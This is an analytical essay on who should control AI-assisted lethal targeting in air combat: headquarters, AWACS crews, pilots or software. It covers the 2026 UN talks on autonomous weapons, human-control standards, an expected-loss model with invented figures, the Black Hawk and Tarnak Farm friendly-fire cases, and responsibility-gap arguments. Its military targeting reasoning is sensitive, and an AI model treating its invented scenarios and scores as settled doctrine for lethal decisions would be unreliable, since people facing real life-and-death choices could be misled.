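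France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts partly autonomous ones that remain under human command. A French mission commander could probably let a drone choose its route to a launcher, but letting it choose which launchers to attack would be much harder to reconcile with that policy.

### What the 2026 talks decided

In 2026, diplomats tried to turn these national formulas into a common one. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a text that all the others support.

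The group of experts adopted its final report on 4 September. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report a week later to the committee preparing the November Review Conference. He called the result "monumental", according to an automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The report includes a description of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility.

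The description draws a distinction that pilots could use, between a group of targets chosen by people and a category within which the system finds its own targets. During the September session, the chair recorded that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping, such as a particular formation, that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. A pilot who tells a drone to attack the three launchers parked by the bridge has chosen the targets. If the pilot instead tells it to attack any launcher on the road, that is a category, and the drone is working as a LAWS.

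The paragraph on human judgment became shorter or weaker in places as the talks went on. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, the draft then called for a responsible chain of command, limits on the time, place, scale and type of target, a way to deactivate the weapon, and an assurance that only a human could change its targets or mission. Human Rights Watch also wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control", but the group settled on "control and human judgment". According to a further United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

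Another change affects training. The 2025 text asked states to ensure that the people operating a weapon understood its capabilities and limits. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the last days of the talks, the chair explained that the revised text asked only that they "can be understood" because understanding is difficult to ensure. A state might satisfy the new version by providing a good manual, even if the pilot has not read it.

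Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a report based largely on The Guardian's coverage, adds that the draft had required a human to verify AI-identified targets before a strike, until the United States and Russia had that requirement removed. The rule would have been the most direct statement yet of what a pilot must do, so its removal matters more than the dispute over word order.

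The American objection was partly legal. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records that the United States called "context-appropriate human judgment and control" a new term and not a requirement of the law of armed conflict. The United States also warned that states understand such phrases differently. That is true, and a vague phrase can hide disagreement. But the American alternative was to spell out existing duties and the measures that implement them, and a rule on verifying targets would seem to fit that description well.

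Türkiye accepted the rule against weapons changing their own mission, but recorded its understanding that a drone may still act autonomously within limits that a human authorised earlier. This matters for drones that lose contact, because on that reading a drone could take over a lost drone's job if somebody had approved the substitution before take-off.

The Review Conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November, did not open treaty negotiations. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that, after Russia refused the word "negotiate", states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. Løvold favours a treaty, but other accounts agree on the outcome. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument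 should be legally binding.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations, as listed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The ICRC (2026) regretted the result of the talks and renewed its call for a binding instrument. In October, 163 states had supported negotiating an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly. No single country has a veto there, so some observers now want to move the talks out of the convention.

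NATO members disagree about whether new rules should be binding. Britain, France, Germany and Türkiye preferred a non-binding text, according to RBC-Ukraine, while Belgium was among the seven sponsors of a treaty. If Belgium joined a treaty that its allies stayed out of, a French pilot might direct a Belgian drone under stricter rules than the French drone beside it. The talks have not yet changed pilots' legal duties, which still come from existing law and national orders.

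### Appropriate judgment and meaningful control

Under the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", the amount of judgment can vary with the weapon and the situation. It can also come from many people, including the commander who sets the area, the engineers who test the software, the instructors who train the pilot and the pilot who gives consent.

Campaigners introduced the term "meaningful human control" around 2013, and states have never agreed on a definition. It usually means that people must keep enough understanding of, and influence over, a use of force to be responsible for it. The focus is therefore on the particular attack and on whether anyone involved could have known that the target was wrong.

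Suppose a commander authorises attacks on launchers in a marked area for two hours, and a fighter pilot supervises three armed drones there. The software finds a vehicle, displays "launcher, 90 per cent" and recommends a drone to attack it. The drone attacks only if the pilot presses a button. The pilot has passed a course on the system, the software has passed its tests, and the pilot can call off an attack until the missile is launched. In a busy minute, six recommendations arrive. The pilot has 24 seconds to spare for them, or four seconds each, and approves all six, including an attack on a fuel truck supplying a hospital.

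This arrangement would probably meet the American standard. The pilot selected every target, so the drones count as semi-autonomous and need no senior approval. A defender could point to human judgment at every stage, from the commander's map to the pilot's button press. A critic might reply that four seconds does not allow an appropriate level of judgment for an attack on a vehicle, but the directive sets no minimum time.

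The same arrangement might well fail the test of meaningful control. The pilot had complete influence over the attack but almost no understanding of it, because the screen showed a label and a percentage but no image to check them against. The commander understood the general plan but had never seen the truck, so nobody was in a position to notice the mistake.

Requiring consent for each shot is therefore a poor measure of control. Suppose a commander's troops have searched an island and found no civilians. The commander could send a drone to attack launchers there for twenty minutes, with a limit of two missiles. The drone would fire without a human approving each shot, yet the commander would know more about who might be killed than the busy pilot does. The experts' 2025 text supports this approach, since its measures for ensuring human judgment and control include limits on target types,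 duration, area and the number of engagements.

The cockpit version would be better if the software showed one proposal at a time, with an infrared image from a second drone, and let proposals lapse when the pilot had no time to examine them, although some launchers would then escape. The law may require these small changes of Britain, France and Germany, because Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. If a second drone was close enough to photograph the truck and nobody had arranged for the pilot to see the picture, the attack could be unlawful even though a human had approved it.

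## When should a decision be delegated to the cockpit or to its software?

The law rules out some arrangements but usually leaves a commander several to choose from. The commander then has to decide which post should hold control (headquarters, an AWACS crew or a fighter pilot) and how much of its work that post should leave to software. These are separate decisions, although people tend to argue about them together. A commander could give a pilot wide authority and no AI, or keep every decision at headquarters and let software make most of them there.

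### What each mission needs

The CSIS study of collaborative drones describes the choice of where to control them from as a trade-off between tactical responsiveness and operational effectiveness. A pilot is usually better able to react to sudden changes in a fight. A command centre is better placed to concentrate aircraft on what matters most to the campaign, because its staff can see the whole plan.

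In their study, a CSIS fellow and three American colonels imagined a coalition war, thirty days old, against an enemy of similar strength, with neither side in control of the air. They considered who should direct the drones in three possible campaigns: counter-air, interdiction (attacks on supplies and transport behind the front) and close air support for troops.

| Mission | Who should direct the drones | Main reason |
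|---|---|---|
| Counter-air: fighter sweeps and attacks on enemy air defences | The pilot | The threat changes suddenly |
| Counter-air: defence against air attack | An AWACS crew or a ground command centre | Aircraft share the work with ships and missile batteries over a large area |
| Interdiction: planned attacks | A command centre | Staff must choose targets carefully and coordinate many weapons |
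| Interdiction: searches for mobile targets in a set area | The pilot | Nobody knows in advance where the targets are |
| Close air support | A controller on the ground with the troops | The ground battle is too chaotic to direct from far away |

In the study's example of a sweep, two F-35s, each with four drones, meet more enemy aircraft than expected. The flight leader sends the drones to jam and harass the enemy while the crewed fighters pull back and consult an AWACS crew or headquarters. So even in a mission that suits cockpit control, the pilot uses that control to gain time and then asks for help. The pilot also needs ready-made tasks for the drones, because there is no time to write new ones.

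In the interdiction example, by contrast, an army battery and a destroyer fire cruise missiles at the same target, and headquarters sends drones to protect the missiles from enemy fighters. A pilot would struggle to arrange this because the pilot controls neither launch.

By this reasoning, one flight could need both arrangements. The bridge attack described earlier is planned interdiction, so headquarters should direct it. If the formation then has to search for a mobile launcher, the pilot should direct the drones.

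CSIS would centralise defence against air attack, even though air defence is extremely fast, because so many weapons share the same sky. NATO learned to delegate in air defence, but the British list of functions also kept most shared resources with sector commanders. The need for speed alone therefore does not justify moving control to a fighter.

These findings come from reasoning about fictional campaigns. CSIS reports no war games or flight trials comparing the arrangements, and calls for both.

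### Planning to fight without headquarters

CSIS assumes that both sides have attacked each other's satellites and networks, but that each can still use its own to support its forces. It also wants pilots to have fast, high-capacity links. The Mitchell Institute (2025), an American airpower think tank, thinks a war with China would destroy or badly degrade the most important links. It believes China has spent 25 years preparing to break up American forces by attacking their networks, and then to destroy the isolated parts with long-range weapons.

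The institute therefore proposes "disaggregated collaborative air operations". Dozens or hundreds of small formations would fight at once, each led by an advanced crewed aircraft, such as an F-35, that would direct older fighters and drones. In *Disconnected by Design*, a shorter version of the proposal, Dahm (2025) calls the lead aircraft "individual airborne command posts". He and the institute think current drones cannot lead formations because they cannot solve complex problems or cope with the unexpected on their own.

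Headquarters would broadcast orders, weather and intelligence, and the fighters would listen without replying, since a transmission could reveal their position. Within a formation, aircraft would exchange data over short distances using weak, narrowly aimed signals. Headquarters would track its own losses by reconnaissance instead of waiting for reports.

Headquarters could partly solve the problem of outdated information by broadcasting a ceasefire or a new list of protected sites, which the pilot could receive without transmitting. But the pilot couldn't ask whether a particular vehicle belonged to special forces, and headquarters wouldn't know whether the pilot had received the broadcast. The U.S. Air Force addresses misunderstandings about authority by having subordinates explain their orders back, but a pilot who can't transmit would have to do this before take-off.

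Deliberate radio silence also complicates conditions-based authority. An order that gives the pilot authority when contact is lost might never take effect, because the radio still works and the pilot is choosing not to use it. The order could instead give the pilot authority when the formation enters a marked area. Headquarters would then know roughly when the pilot had begun to decide alone, which it would not know if each pilot judged when transmitting had become too dangerous.

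The Mitchell Institute accepts that its concept gives up efficiency and concentrated force in exchange for survival. For example, two silent formations could attack the same launcher while another launcher escapes. It also lists as practical weaknesses that the bases must survive missile attacks, that supplies must arrive without anyone requesting them, and that an enemy may learn to detect the short-range links. The paper also recommends buying many more F-35s, so it is partly a budget argument.

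Its real-world examples support only part of the proposal. From 2015, F-22 pilots over Syria told other aircraft where and when to attack. Israeli F-35s led as many as 100 aircraft against Iran in 2024 and more than 200 in June 2025. These operations are good evidence that crews of advanced fighters can guide other aircraft, but the institute doesn't report that the crews had lost contact with headquarters. A raid by 200 aircraft is also the kind of large strike package the concept is meant to replace.

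CSIS and the Mitchell Institute both expect a powerful enemy, so they disagree mainly about communication links. They also differ on workload, with CSIS worrying that data will overwhelm pilots and the institute expecting the F-35's software to free them from managing sensors. Neither tests whether this would save pilots enough time to direct a whole formation, and the earlier workload calculation suggests it might not.

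A sensible compromise is to follow the CSIS division while the links work and have crews practise cockpit control as a fallback. A formation that loses contact can still attack a bridge as planned, because staff chose the target beforehand, but it cannot take over air defence for a whole region, because its pilots cannot coordinate with missile crews they cannot reach.

### What should the pilot leave to software?

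Verney and Vinçotte offer four criteria for deciding when to move control to a fighter. Three concern the sensitivity of the mission: the risk to friendly crews, the risk of collateral damage, and the risk to the rest of the campaign. The fourth is who has the best view of the situation.

The same criteria are useful for deciding how much to leave to software, but Verney and Vinçotte don't say how to weigh them. Suppose a launcher beside a school is preparing to fire at a friendly aircraft. The risk to the crew is a reason to decide quickly, but a hasty decision could endanger the children. There may also be no single answer to "who sees best", since a drone may have the clearest image of the launcher while only headquarters knows the school is open.

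Verney and Vinçotte prefer to keep a fighter crew on the loop because, as a general rule, the more information there is and the faster events move, the more the human will have to supervise instead of choosing each action. Well-staffed posts with more time can keep the human in the loop. This rule fairly describes what a busy pilot can manage, but it doesn't establish that supervision is good enough.

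Under one proposal, humans would be taken out of the loop only in an "exceptional but defined situation", which includes "very high-intensity engagement" as well as missile defence. Missile defence is reasonably narrow, but "very high-intensity engagement" could describe most of a major war. A usable definition would have to be much more specific. For instance, a commander might let drones shoot at missiles flying towards a tanker, within one marked corridor, for twenty minutes.

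Verney and Vinçotte accept software that follows rules set in advance, but consider the real-time use of machine learning "probably not desirable" because its proposals may be unpredictable and conflict with human ethics. They would reconsider if the learning software had been thoroughly validated.

"Real-time" could mean two things here. Engineers might train a model before the mission and then freeze it, so the aircraft carries the version they tested. Or the model might keep learning during the mission, in which case it could behave differently by the time it proposes a target. The objection is much stronger in the second case, because no test before take-off can cover how the model will behave after it changes.

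However, freezing a model doesn't make it reliable everywhere. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston that would do worse over Russia or Germany, where the landscape is different. The model's confidence may be just as high when it is wrong, so the pilot would get no warning.

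### Does reliable AI remove the ethical problem?

Verney and Vinçotte claim that supervised control raises "no evident ethical issues" when the AI is trusted and reliable. This is plausible for some tasks, such as moving a drone to a better position, where little is at stake if the pilot can move it back. It is much less plausible when the software proposes whom to attack.

The software's reliability depends on the task and the place. Software that almost never confuses missiles with aircraft over the sea may often confuse launchers with fuel trucks in a town. A pilot who has learned to trust it over the sea will probably trust it as much in the town. Long experience of accurate advice can also make automation bias worse.

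Even when a launcher has been identified correctly, somebody still has to judge whether destroying it is proportionate to the risk to people living next to it. Software that ranks the attack first has already made much of that judgment.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that on-the-loop supervision fails in realistic combat because the decision window is short and operators defer to the machine. It adds that autonomous software is most useful when communications fail, but nobody can recall it then. The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could obtain waivers, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt.

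A legal minimum of five seconds would at least rule out the two-second veto. But a proper check took 12 seconds in the earlier workload example, so a pilot could comply with the rule and still do little more than read a label. If three proposals appear together for five seconds, the pilot has less than two seconds for each. A better rule would guarantee time for each decision and require the software to show evidence the pilot can check in that time.

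### The final human decision and the cost of delay

Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, argues that software should carry out actions and supply information, while people make the final decisions, including those on lethal force. Visser reasons that priorities depend on politics and context, and that deciding to strike involves human intent as well as a measurement of capability. People can also take over when automation fails, and their unpredictable reactions can surprise an enemy.

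The argument about priorities is the most persuasive, because no sensor can measure whether a tanker matters more than a bridge. The argument about surprise is weaker, because a programmer can make software unpredictable too, and a commander needs surprise to serve the plan.

Visser illustrates the approach with three imagined missions. In the first, two F-35s lose most of their communications on the way to attack a hardened facility. The pilots weigh fuel, the threat and the risk to others, choose a safer route, and then release missiles that guide themselves to the target. In the second, a Ghost Bat, an Australian combat drone, recommends changing the formation because of a new threat. The mission commander lets the drones make small manoeuvres but keeps the decision on lethal force. In the third, surveillance aircraft rearrange their own sensors to follow hostile ships, and a human mission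 commander decides whether to recommend a strike.

Visser's examples are good illustrations of how to divide a mission into actions and decisions. In the second, the drones manoeuvre without approval for each move, so the pilot supervises their movement (on the loop) but must approve any use of force (in the loop). However, the examples give people time to think, which makes human control look easier than it would be with a missile ten seconds away.

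Frank Kendall, the US Air Force secretary from 2021 to 2025, argued for speed in December 2023, saying "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," according to Air Education and Training Command's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He accepted that people could watch the AI but said they would also lose if they tried to intervene. If he is right, the pilot's veto in Verney and Vinçotte's proposal would be of very little use in the fastest fights.

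In July 2026, Kendall argued more carefully that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it", but "you got to be confident of that". According to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026), he thought the machine should first outperform people at their best, not only when they are tired or afraid. He also wanted simulations to record whether human interventions were necessary, which would let an air force find out how often a veto prevents a mistake and how often it causes one.

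His example was a soldier on a firing range deciding whether to shoot at pop-up targets, a task he could easily imagine AI doing perfectly. The correct decision for each target on a range is known, but nobody has a correct answer for whether striking a launcher is worth the risk to the people next door, so it is hard to know what a "better" decision would mean there.

Kendall also observed that a police robot could be programmed never to shoot. The same reasoning applies to drones, because a frightened pilot may fire early to stay alive, but a commander can order a drone to wait even if that means losing it. Removing the crew can therefore make it easier to delay a decision, although advocates of AI usually emphasise that it speeds decisions up.

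### Comparing the expected losses

Visser is mainly worried about wrong actions and Kendall about late ones. A commander can compare the two risks by calculating an expected loss for each option:

Expected loss = (chance of acting too late × cost of being late) + (chance of a wrong action × cost of that action)

All the figures below are invented. In the first case, a missile seems to be flying towards a tanker aircraft. If nobody stops it in time, losing the aircraft and its crew counts as a loss of 100 points. If it is really a friendly fighter, shooting it down counts as a loss of 80. In the second case, a vehicle that looks like a launcher is driving past houses. Letting a launcher escape counts as a loss of 10 points because there may be another chance tomorrow, but attacking the wrong vehicle and killing civilians counts as a loss of 200.

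| Who decides | Missile: late / wrong | Missile: expected loss | Vehicle: late / wrong | Vehicle: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 90% / 0.5% | 90 + 0.4 = 90.4 | 60% / 1% | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| Pilot, with software advice | 40% / 1% | 40 + 0.8 = 40.8 | 25% / 5% | 2.5 + 10 = 12.5 |
| Software, unless the pilot stops it | 5% / 3% | 5 + 2.4 = 7.4 | 5% / 12% | 0.5 + 24 = 24.5 |
| Nobody: hold fire | 100% / 0% | 100 | 100% / 0% | 10 |

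Software is the best choice against the missile, even though it makes three times as many mistakes as the pilot. Kendall's test, that AI should decide once it decides better than a person, may therefore be too strict when a slow answer is almost useless. For the vehicle, headquarters is the best choice and software is the worst. If the link to headquarters fails, holding fire (10) is still better than letting the pilot decide (12.5), so a lost link is not always a reason to delegate.

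The results change if the launcher is about to fire at a base, because the penalty for being late might rise to 50. The pilot's expected loss is then 22.5, against 26.5 for software and 32 for headquarters. Headquarters' delay is worthwhile only if the staff's extra checks make the decision more accurate. With the original penalties and the pilot's 5 per cent error rate, headquarters would have an expected loss of 16, which is higher than the pilot's.

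Kendall's point about robots matters here too. If the missile is heading for a cheap drone worth 2 points, the expected loss is 1.6 points if the pilot decides, 2.5 if the software decides, and 2 if nobody fires. There is therefore no longer any reason to let the software shoot quickly.

The missile case is less clear-cut in practice than in the table because a crew can wrongly believe it is under attack, as the crew of USS Gettysburg did in 2024. According to Task & Purpose, investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that action at several levels could have prevented it. Marine Corps Times reported that rushed training and failed equipment had contributed. A high human error rate would make software look better in the table, but the commander might gain more by training the crew and repairing the equipment.

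### What the comparison leaves out

Error rates are the hardest figures to find. In the vehicle example, software would have to be wrong less than 3.75 per cent of the time to do better than headquarters. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need 79 independent trials without a mistake. The trials would also have to resemble the real war, which is hard to ensure because an enemy can build a decoy that no tester has seen. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that opponents may also corrupt the training data or feed the software misleading inputs.

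An average also doesn't show whether errors are likely to happen together. Suppose ten drones each have a 3 per cent chance of mistaking a different friendly aircraft for an enemy. On average, they will misidentify 0.3 aircraft. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten make the mistake is less than one in a thousand trillion. If a fault in shared software affects them all, that chance could be as high as 3 per cent. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but with the shared fault a commander is far more likely to lose a whole formation at once.

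People can repeat an error as well. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reports that, according to US Central Command, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026. All six crew members survived. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* relays a Wall Street Journal account, based on unnamed sources, that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot misidentified all three and fired a missile at each. If that account is right, the pilot had several chances to notice the mistake and didn't. A commander could limit this kind of damage by requiring a fresh check after the first shot, whether a pilot or software is deciding.

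The formula also treats a missed launcher and a dead civilian as losses that differ only in size. But a launcher that escapes may come back within reach, while a missile strike cannot be undone. This makes waiting more valuable than the table suggests. Suppose the pilot waits two minutes for a second drone to photograph the vehicle. The chance of being late rises from 25 to 40 per cent, but the chance of a wrong attack falls from 5 to 1 per cent. The expected loss is 6 points, lower than for any option in the table. A commander who compares only immediate decisions could miss this option.

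The harm from escalation is even harder to estimate. Suppose the apparent missile shows up during a tense standoff and may be another country's patrol aircraft. If shooting it down could start a war, the penalty for a wrong action might be 5,000 points instead of 80. The software's expected loss then rises to 155, compared with 115 for headquarters, 100 for holding fire and 90 for the pilot. This makes the software the worst choice, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. The 5,000 figure is little more than a guess, though, because the actual harm depends on how the other government responds.

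Some duties should limit which options are compared, rather than count as losses in the comparison. If the launcher near the houses is about to fire at a city, being late might count as a loss of 100 points. The software then has the lowest expected loss, at 29, against 35 for the pilot and 62 for headquarters. It also has a 12 per cent chance of attacking the wrong vehicle and killing civilians. Saving time doesn't cancel the attacker's duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. A commander should first remove every option that skips a feasible check or is expected to cause excessive harm to civilians, and compare only those that remain. Sometimes the only option left will be to hold fire, even if an attack has a lower expected loss.

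## Who answers for a delegated decision that goes wrong?

An attack can kill the wrong people even when the commander chose the best lawful option. Someone then has to explain the decision and, if at fault, face punishment. Holding people to account in this way proved difficult in two American cases without AI, in which an AWACS crew and a pair of fighter pilots shared control.

### The Black Hawks over Iraq

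On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. A coalition was enforcing a no-fly zone there. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reviewed the official investigation and the prosecutions that followed.

The orders divided the work clearly enough. The AWACS crew, flying over Turkey, controlled coalition aircraft in the zone, warned them of threats and identified unknown aircraft. The F-15 pilots searched the zone before other aircraft entered it. An officer aboard the AWACS represented the director of air operations and could stop a fighter from attacking. Pilots had to report to him whenever they intercepted an unidentified aircraft.

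The pilots found two slow radar contacts, could not identify them electronically and reported them twice to the AWACS crew. The crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area, and the AWACS was receiving friendly signals from them, but nobody told the pilots. Each pilot then flew past for a look, the leader for three or four seconds and the wingman for two or three. The leader took the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "Tally two" and later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. Each pilot then fired one missile.

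Everyone relied on a check that somebody else had not made. The pilots had heard nothing about friendly helicopters, so they carried on. The leader took the wingman's reply as agreement. The officer aboard the AWACS heard the pilots discussing the intercept, but he was worried about a possible Iraqi trap and expected them to ask for guidance before firing. The helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency and heard none of it.

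The official investigators and GAO later disagreed even about who had held authority. The investigators repeated a former air commander's testimony that the officer aboard the AWACS "had no decision-making authority". GAO found this was wrong. The written order let him stop an engagement, and the director of air operations had delegated urgent decisions to him. About a week before the shootdown, an officer in the same post had told F-15 pilots to break off an attack. They ignored him at first, and the director then told the pilots' representative that this officer's word was final.

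### How the prosecutions ended

The Air Force investigated 14 officers through two commands. One command charged five officers from the AWACS with dereliction of duty, which means failing to do one's job through negligence or worse. The officer leading that inquiry advised against charging any of them with negligent homicide, because he considered the pilots' mistake an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". That description is odd, because the AWACS crew was there to help prevent such a mistake. Only the senior director, who supervised the controllers, faced a court-martial, which acquitted him.

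The other command charged the wingman with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty. A military judge recommended dropping the charges because the leader had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered his question. If so, the leader had already relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. The leader, who had made the wrong identification and fired first, received a letter of reprimand and never stood trial.

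In all, ten officers received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no action. In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force's chief of staff went further, barring both pilots from flying for three years and three AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least three. One official who had worked on the case counted more than 130 separate mistakes, but no court convicted anyone.

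GAO found no evidence that senior officials had improperly influenced the prosecutions, but it could not rule this out because the Pentagon refused to let it interview the officers who had made the decisions.

### Tarnak Farm

Authority was much clearer on the night of 17 April 2002, when two American F-16s were returning from a patrol over Afghanistan under AWACS control. Their pilots saw gunfire near Kandahar, where Canadian soldiers were training at the Tarnak Farm range.

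The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Air Events* (2002), part of the Canadian investigation, reports that the AWACS mission crew commander refused every request to use weapons. He had a hunch that friendly troops were nearby, and his crew was asking the air operations centre for instructions. A controller told the wingman, Major Harry Schmidt, to stand by and later to hold fire, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident*. Schmidt then declared self-defence and dropped a laser-guided bomb, which killed four soldiers and injured eight.

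When Schmidt claimed self-defence, the decision passed to him. The mission crew commander felt that he could no longer intervene, and the Canadian board thought the commander had good reason. An order to disengage reached the pilots ten seconds after the bomb hit, and only two minutes after the operations centre first learned of the gunfire. If Schmidt had waited one more minute, the order would have come in time.

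The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry (2002) concluded that the "proximate fault" lay with the two pilots. The board also found that the pilots had not behaved like people under attack. They circled the gunfire for several minutes without trying to evade it, and stayed nearby after the bomb exploded.

Other people had made the mistake easier, though. The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Detailed Findings* (2002) notes that neither the F-16 pilots nor the AWACS crew knew about the range. It was in the airspace order, but the squadron's planners had removed low-altitude information from the pilots' maps to make them readable. Schmidt was chief of the squadron's planning cell. The AWACS planners had also filtered their data. The pilots did not give the exact position of the gunfire when they reported it, so the controllers had little chance of matching it to the exercise.

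Schmidt initially faced charges of manslaughter and aggravated assault. Neither pilot was court-martialled, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF won't court-martial F-16 pilots*, and the flight leader, Major William Umbach, received a reprimand for leadership failures. Schmidt accepted a hearing before a general instead of a court-martial. The U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident* reports that in 2004 the general found Schmidt had used self-defence as a pretext for attacking. The Air Force fined him and barred him from flying its aircraft. His lawyer called him a scapegoat for his commanders' poor planning, according to Fox News' *Pilot Who Bombed Canadians Has Pay Docked*.

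Schmidt later sued the Air Force for publishing the reprimand. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a judge ruled against him because the public interest in disclosure outweighed his privacy.

Sharing control had nearly opposite effects on blame in the two cases. Over Iraq, one person's mistake often became a reason not to punish another. The pilots' error protected the AWACS crew from homicide charges, and the lead pilot's haste protected the wingman. At Tarnak Farm, the controllers had clearly refused permission and investigators had recordings, so the decision to bomb was plainly Schmidt's. The pilots took the blame, although a complete map might have prevented the attack.

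If the AI software in a fighter labels a track as an incoming missile, as the Patriot computers did with a British Tornado in 2003, the pilot may gain the right to fire in self-defence without permission. A controller may then step back when the pilot most needs a second opinion.

### A fuel truck near a hospital

The arguments about responsibility for AI are easier to compare when applied to the same accident. In the earlier invented example, a busy pilot was authorised to attack launchers in a marked area, and the pilot's drones hit a fuel truck supplying a nearby hospital. Suppose now that the software proposes six missile-target pairings, and each goes ahead unless the pilot objects within ten seconds. The pilot sees the truck labelled "launcher" and does not object, and the strike kills three people.

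Investigators later establish what each person had decided and known.

| Person | What they decided | What they knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | To delegate the attacks and allow a ten-second veto | The software had passed its tests | The tests covered only open country |
| Pilot | To let the pairing stand | The software had usually been right in training | It sometimes mistook trucks carrying long pipes for launchers |
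| Developer | To train the software mainly on desert images | It had trouble with trucks carrying long pipes | Where the air force would use it |
| Certifier | To approve the software for open country | Nobody had tested it near towns | The marked area included the edge of a town |

Each person involved could truthfully say that the mistake depended on something they did not know. The state they all serve bought the software and deployed the force, but a court could not imprison it.

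### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that for some deaths caused by autonomous weapons, there would be nobody whom it was fair to hold responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A war can be fought justly only if it is fair to hold somebody responsible for the deaths in it.
2. A weapon that learns and chooses its own targets will sometimes act in ways that its programmers could not predict or control. Blaming them is unfair, especially if they warned the buyer of this risk.
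3. The officer who sent the weapon did not control its choice either. Blaming the officer becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous.
4. Nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon, so holding it responsible makes no sense.
5. There will therefore be deaths for which it is not fair to hold anybody responsible, and using such weapons in war is wrong.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders can't fully control but are too young to be fully responsible for them.

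The fuel truck case does not fit this argument exactly, because a pilot could have stopped the attack. But the third premise could also apply to the pilot. With ten seconds to check this pairing and five others to check in the same minute, the pilot may have had little more control over the choice than the commander had.

Many critics reject the third premise. The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that a human still decides to send an autonomous weapon into a particular battle, and can be accountable for that decision. In the invented case, the commander approved a short veto in an area that included part of a town, and it would be fair to ask the commander to justify that. However, the approval makes the commander responsible for taking a risk, not for choosing to kill these three people. If the commander had asked where the software was safe to use and received a wrong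 answer, the commander would bear little blame even for the risk.

Other critics reject the second premise. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), the philosopher Michael Robillard argued that a machine's apparent choices ultimately come from the people who designed and deployed it. The developer of the pairing software chose the desert images and knew about the pipes. If the developer hid the problem, the developer bears much of the blame. If the developer reported it, blame depends on who received the warning and what they did with it.

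Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), proposed dividing responsibility among everyone in the chain, including civilian developers. The proposal reflects how armed forces actually make decisions. But dividing responsibility can end without a conviction, as in the Black Hawk case, where 14 officers came under investigation and no court convicted any of them. It works only if each person's share is large and definite enough to enforce.

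The first premise is also open to doubt. People already die in war from accidents that are nobody's fault, as when a fin jams on a well-maintained missile, and few would say that such an accident makes a war unjust. Sparrow's argument is most persuasive when an army knows in advance that its weapon will make mistakes nobody can answer for, and uses it anyway. The fuel truck is a less clear example because somebody could have foreseen the mistake by putting the right facts together.

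### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned this concern about who knew what into a test with two conditions for meaningful human control. They based the conditions on a philosophical theory of when people control their own actions. Neither condition requires a person to press a button for every shot.

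The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The commander wanted to destroy launchers and avoid harming civilians. The software responded to the shape of the truck, but it had no information about the hospital, so the presence of hospitals nearby could not change its recommendation to attack. It therefore failed to track the commander's aim of avoiding civilian harm. A map of protected sites would have helped, but only for the sites marked on it.

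Under the tracing condition, at least one person in the chain of design and use must understand what the system can do and appreciate their moral responsibility for its effects. In the invented case, nobody did. The certifier knew that the software was untested near towns, and the commander knew the area. If they had spoken even briefly, one of them would have understood the danger.

On this view, the pilot's veto matters much less than it first appears to, because requiring the pilot to press "yes" would not have given anybody the missing information. It would have helped more to write "open country only" on the certificate and require the commander to compare that limit with the marked area before signing the order.

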